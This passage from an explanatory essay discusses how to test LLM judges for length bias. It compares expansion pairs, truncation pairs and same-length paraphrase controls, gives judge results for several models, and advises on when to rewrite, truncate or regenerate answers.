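*Judging the Judges* avoids some of these problems by using two kinds of answer pair. In the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer (64 words on average) and a version with more elaboration but no new facts (178 words), so the judge should ideally call a tie. In the 25 truncation pairs, software cut a good answer from an average of 485 words to 182, always at the end of a sentence, so the judge should prefer the complete answer.

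A judge that simply likes length will prefer the longer text in both kinds of pair. One that cares about content will prefer it only in the truncation pairs. One that notices neither will show no preference in the first and pick the complete answer half the time in the second. These are the results with an ordinary prompt, where the preference for length is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter:

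| Judge | Expansion pairs: preference for length | Truncation pairs: chose the complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | 100% |

The margin of error with 50 pairs can be as large as 28 points, so only the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. They also depend on the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step, GPT-4o's preference for length rose to +26 points and Claude's to +6. (Claude chose the complete answer in 96% of truncation pairs with that prompt.)

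In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the base answer. The paper keeps these pairs and counts preferences by which text was actually longer. This is a sensible way to measure a preference for length, but the longer text in those pairs is the base answer, so a judge that chose it was not rewarding the added elaboration. The paper still lists among its main claims that all the judges preferred concise answers, which contradicts these corrected figures.

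Truncating an answer avoids the side effects of rewriting it. The remaining sentences are unchanged, and the researcher knows exactly what is missing. But the longer text is also the better one, so researchers can't use truncation pairs alone to detect a length bias.

### A paraphrase that should have been harmless

Another control is a paraphrase as long as the original text. If shortening the text changes the outcome and the paraphrase doesn't, length seems to be the cause. Hristov (2026) tried this in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, a study of reasoning models that solve tasks in several steps. Hristov rewrote the models' earlier reasoning more compactly and let them continue. The models wrote less new reasoning in 151 of 172 comparisons and solved about as many tasks as before (166 of 174, compared with 165).

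The control was a paraphrase of the earlier reasoning with 90% to 110% of the original number of words. The amount of new reasoning increased by a median of only 0.7%, as would be expected if the compact form mattered and the rewording didn't. Hristov doesn't attribute the effect to length, though, because the paraphrase evidently damaged the reasoning in some way. The number of successful attempts fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69. A model that has lost information may need extra reasoning to recover it, which could conceal any shortening that the new wording caused.

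A paraphrase of the same length can still change an answer's content. The compact versions did less damage than the paraphrases even though they were meant to remove text, perhaps partly because Hristov used only cases in which the compact version had passed a review. The reviewer had to confirm that every relevant fact, number, uncertainty, conclusion and rejected alternative was still there. The same model wrote and reviewed the compact versions, so it could have missed its own typical errors. Two people without technical training also checked 12 pairs. One accepted all of them, while the other reported a problem in two and was unsure about a third, partly because of unfamiliar terms.

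### Choosing between rewriting, truncating and regenerating

Generating new answers is a better way to find out what users will receive than rewriting existing ones. A developer who wants to know whether a 100-word limit removes warnings should give the model that limit and count the warnings. Rewriting would show how well the model edits, which may be quite different from how it answers.

Truncation is useful when the product itself cuts answers off, or when the tester wants to know whether a judge notices missing content. Cutting from the end removes conclusions and final caveats more often than openings, so it helps to delete sentences from other places too. For example, a tester can delete a caveat from one copy of an answer and an equally long repetition from another. The two copies are the same length and neither has been through a rewriter, so comparing their scores shows whether the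 judge values the caveat.

Rewriting can test whether a judge or reward model would score the same content differently at another length. The test needs two rewrites of each answer, equal numbers of long and short originals, and instructions that keep the formatting the same. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The change in length should be moderate, because no rewriter can fit the facts of a dense 500-word answer into 50 words. Researchers should then compare the claims in the scored texts and, if the longer ones contain more claims, report the result as the effect of the lengthening instruction rather than the effect of length.
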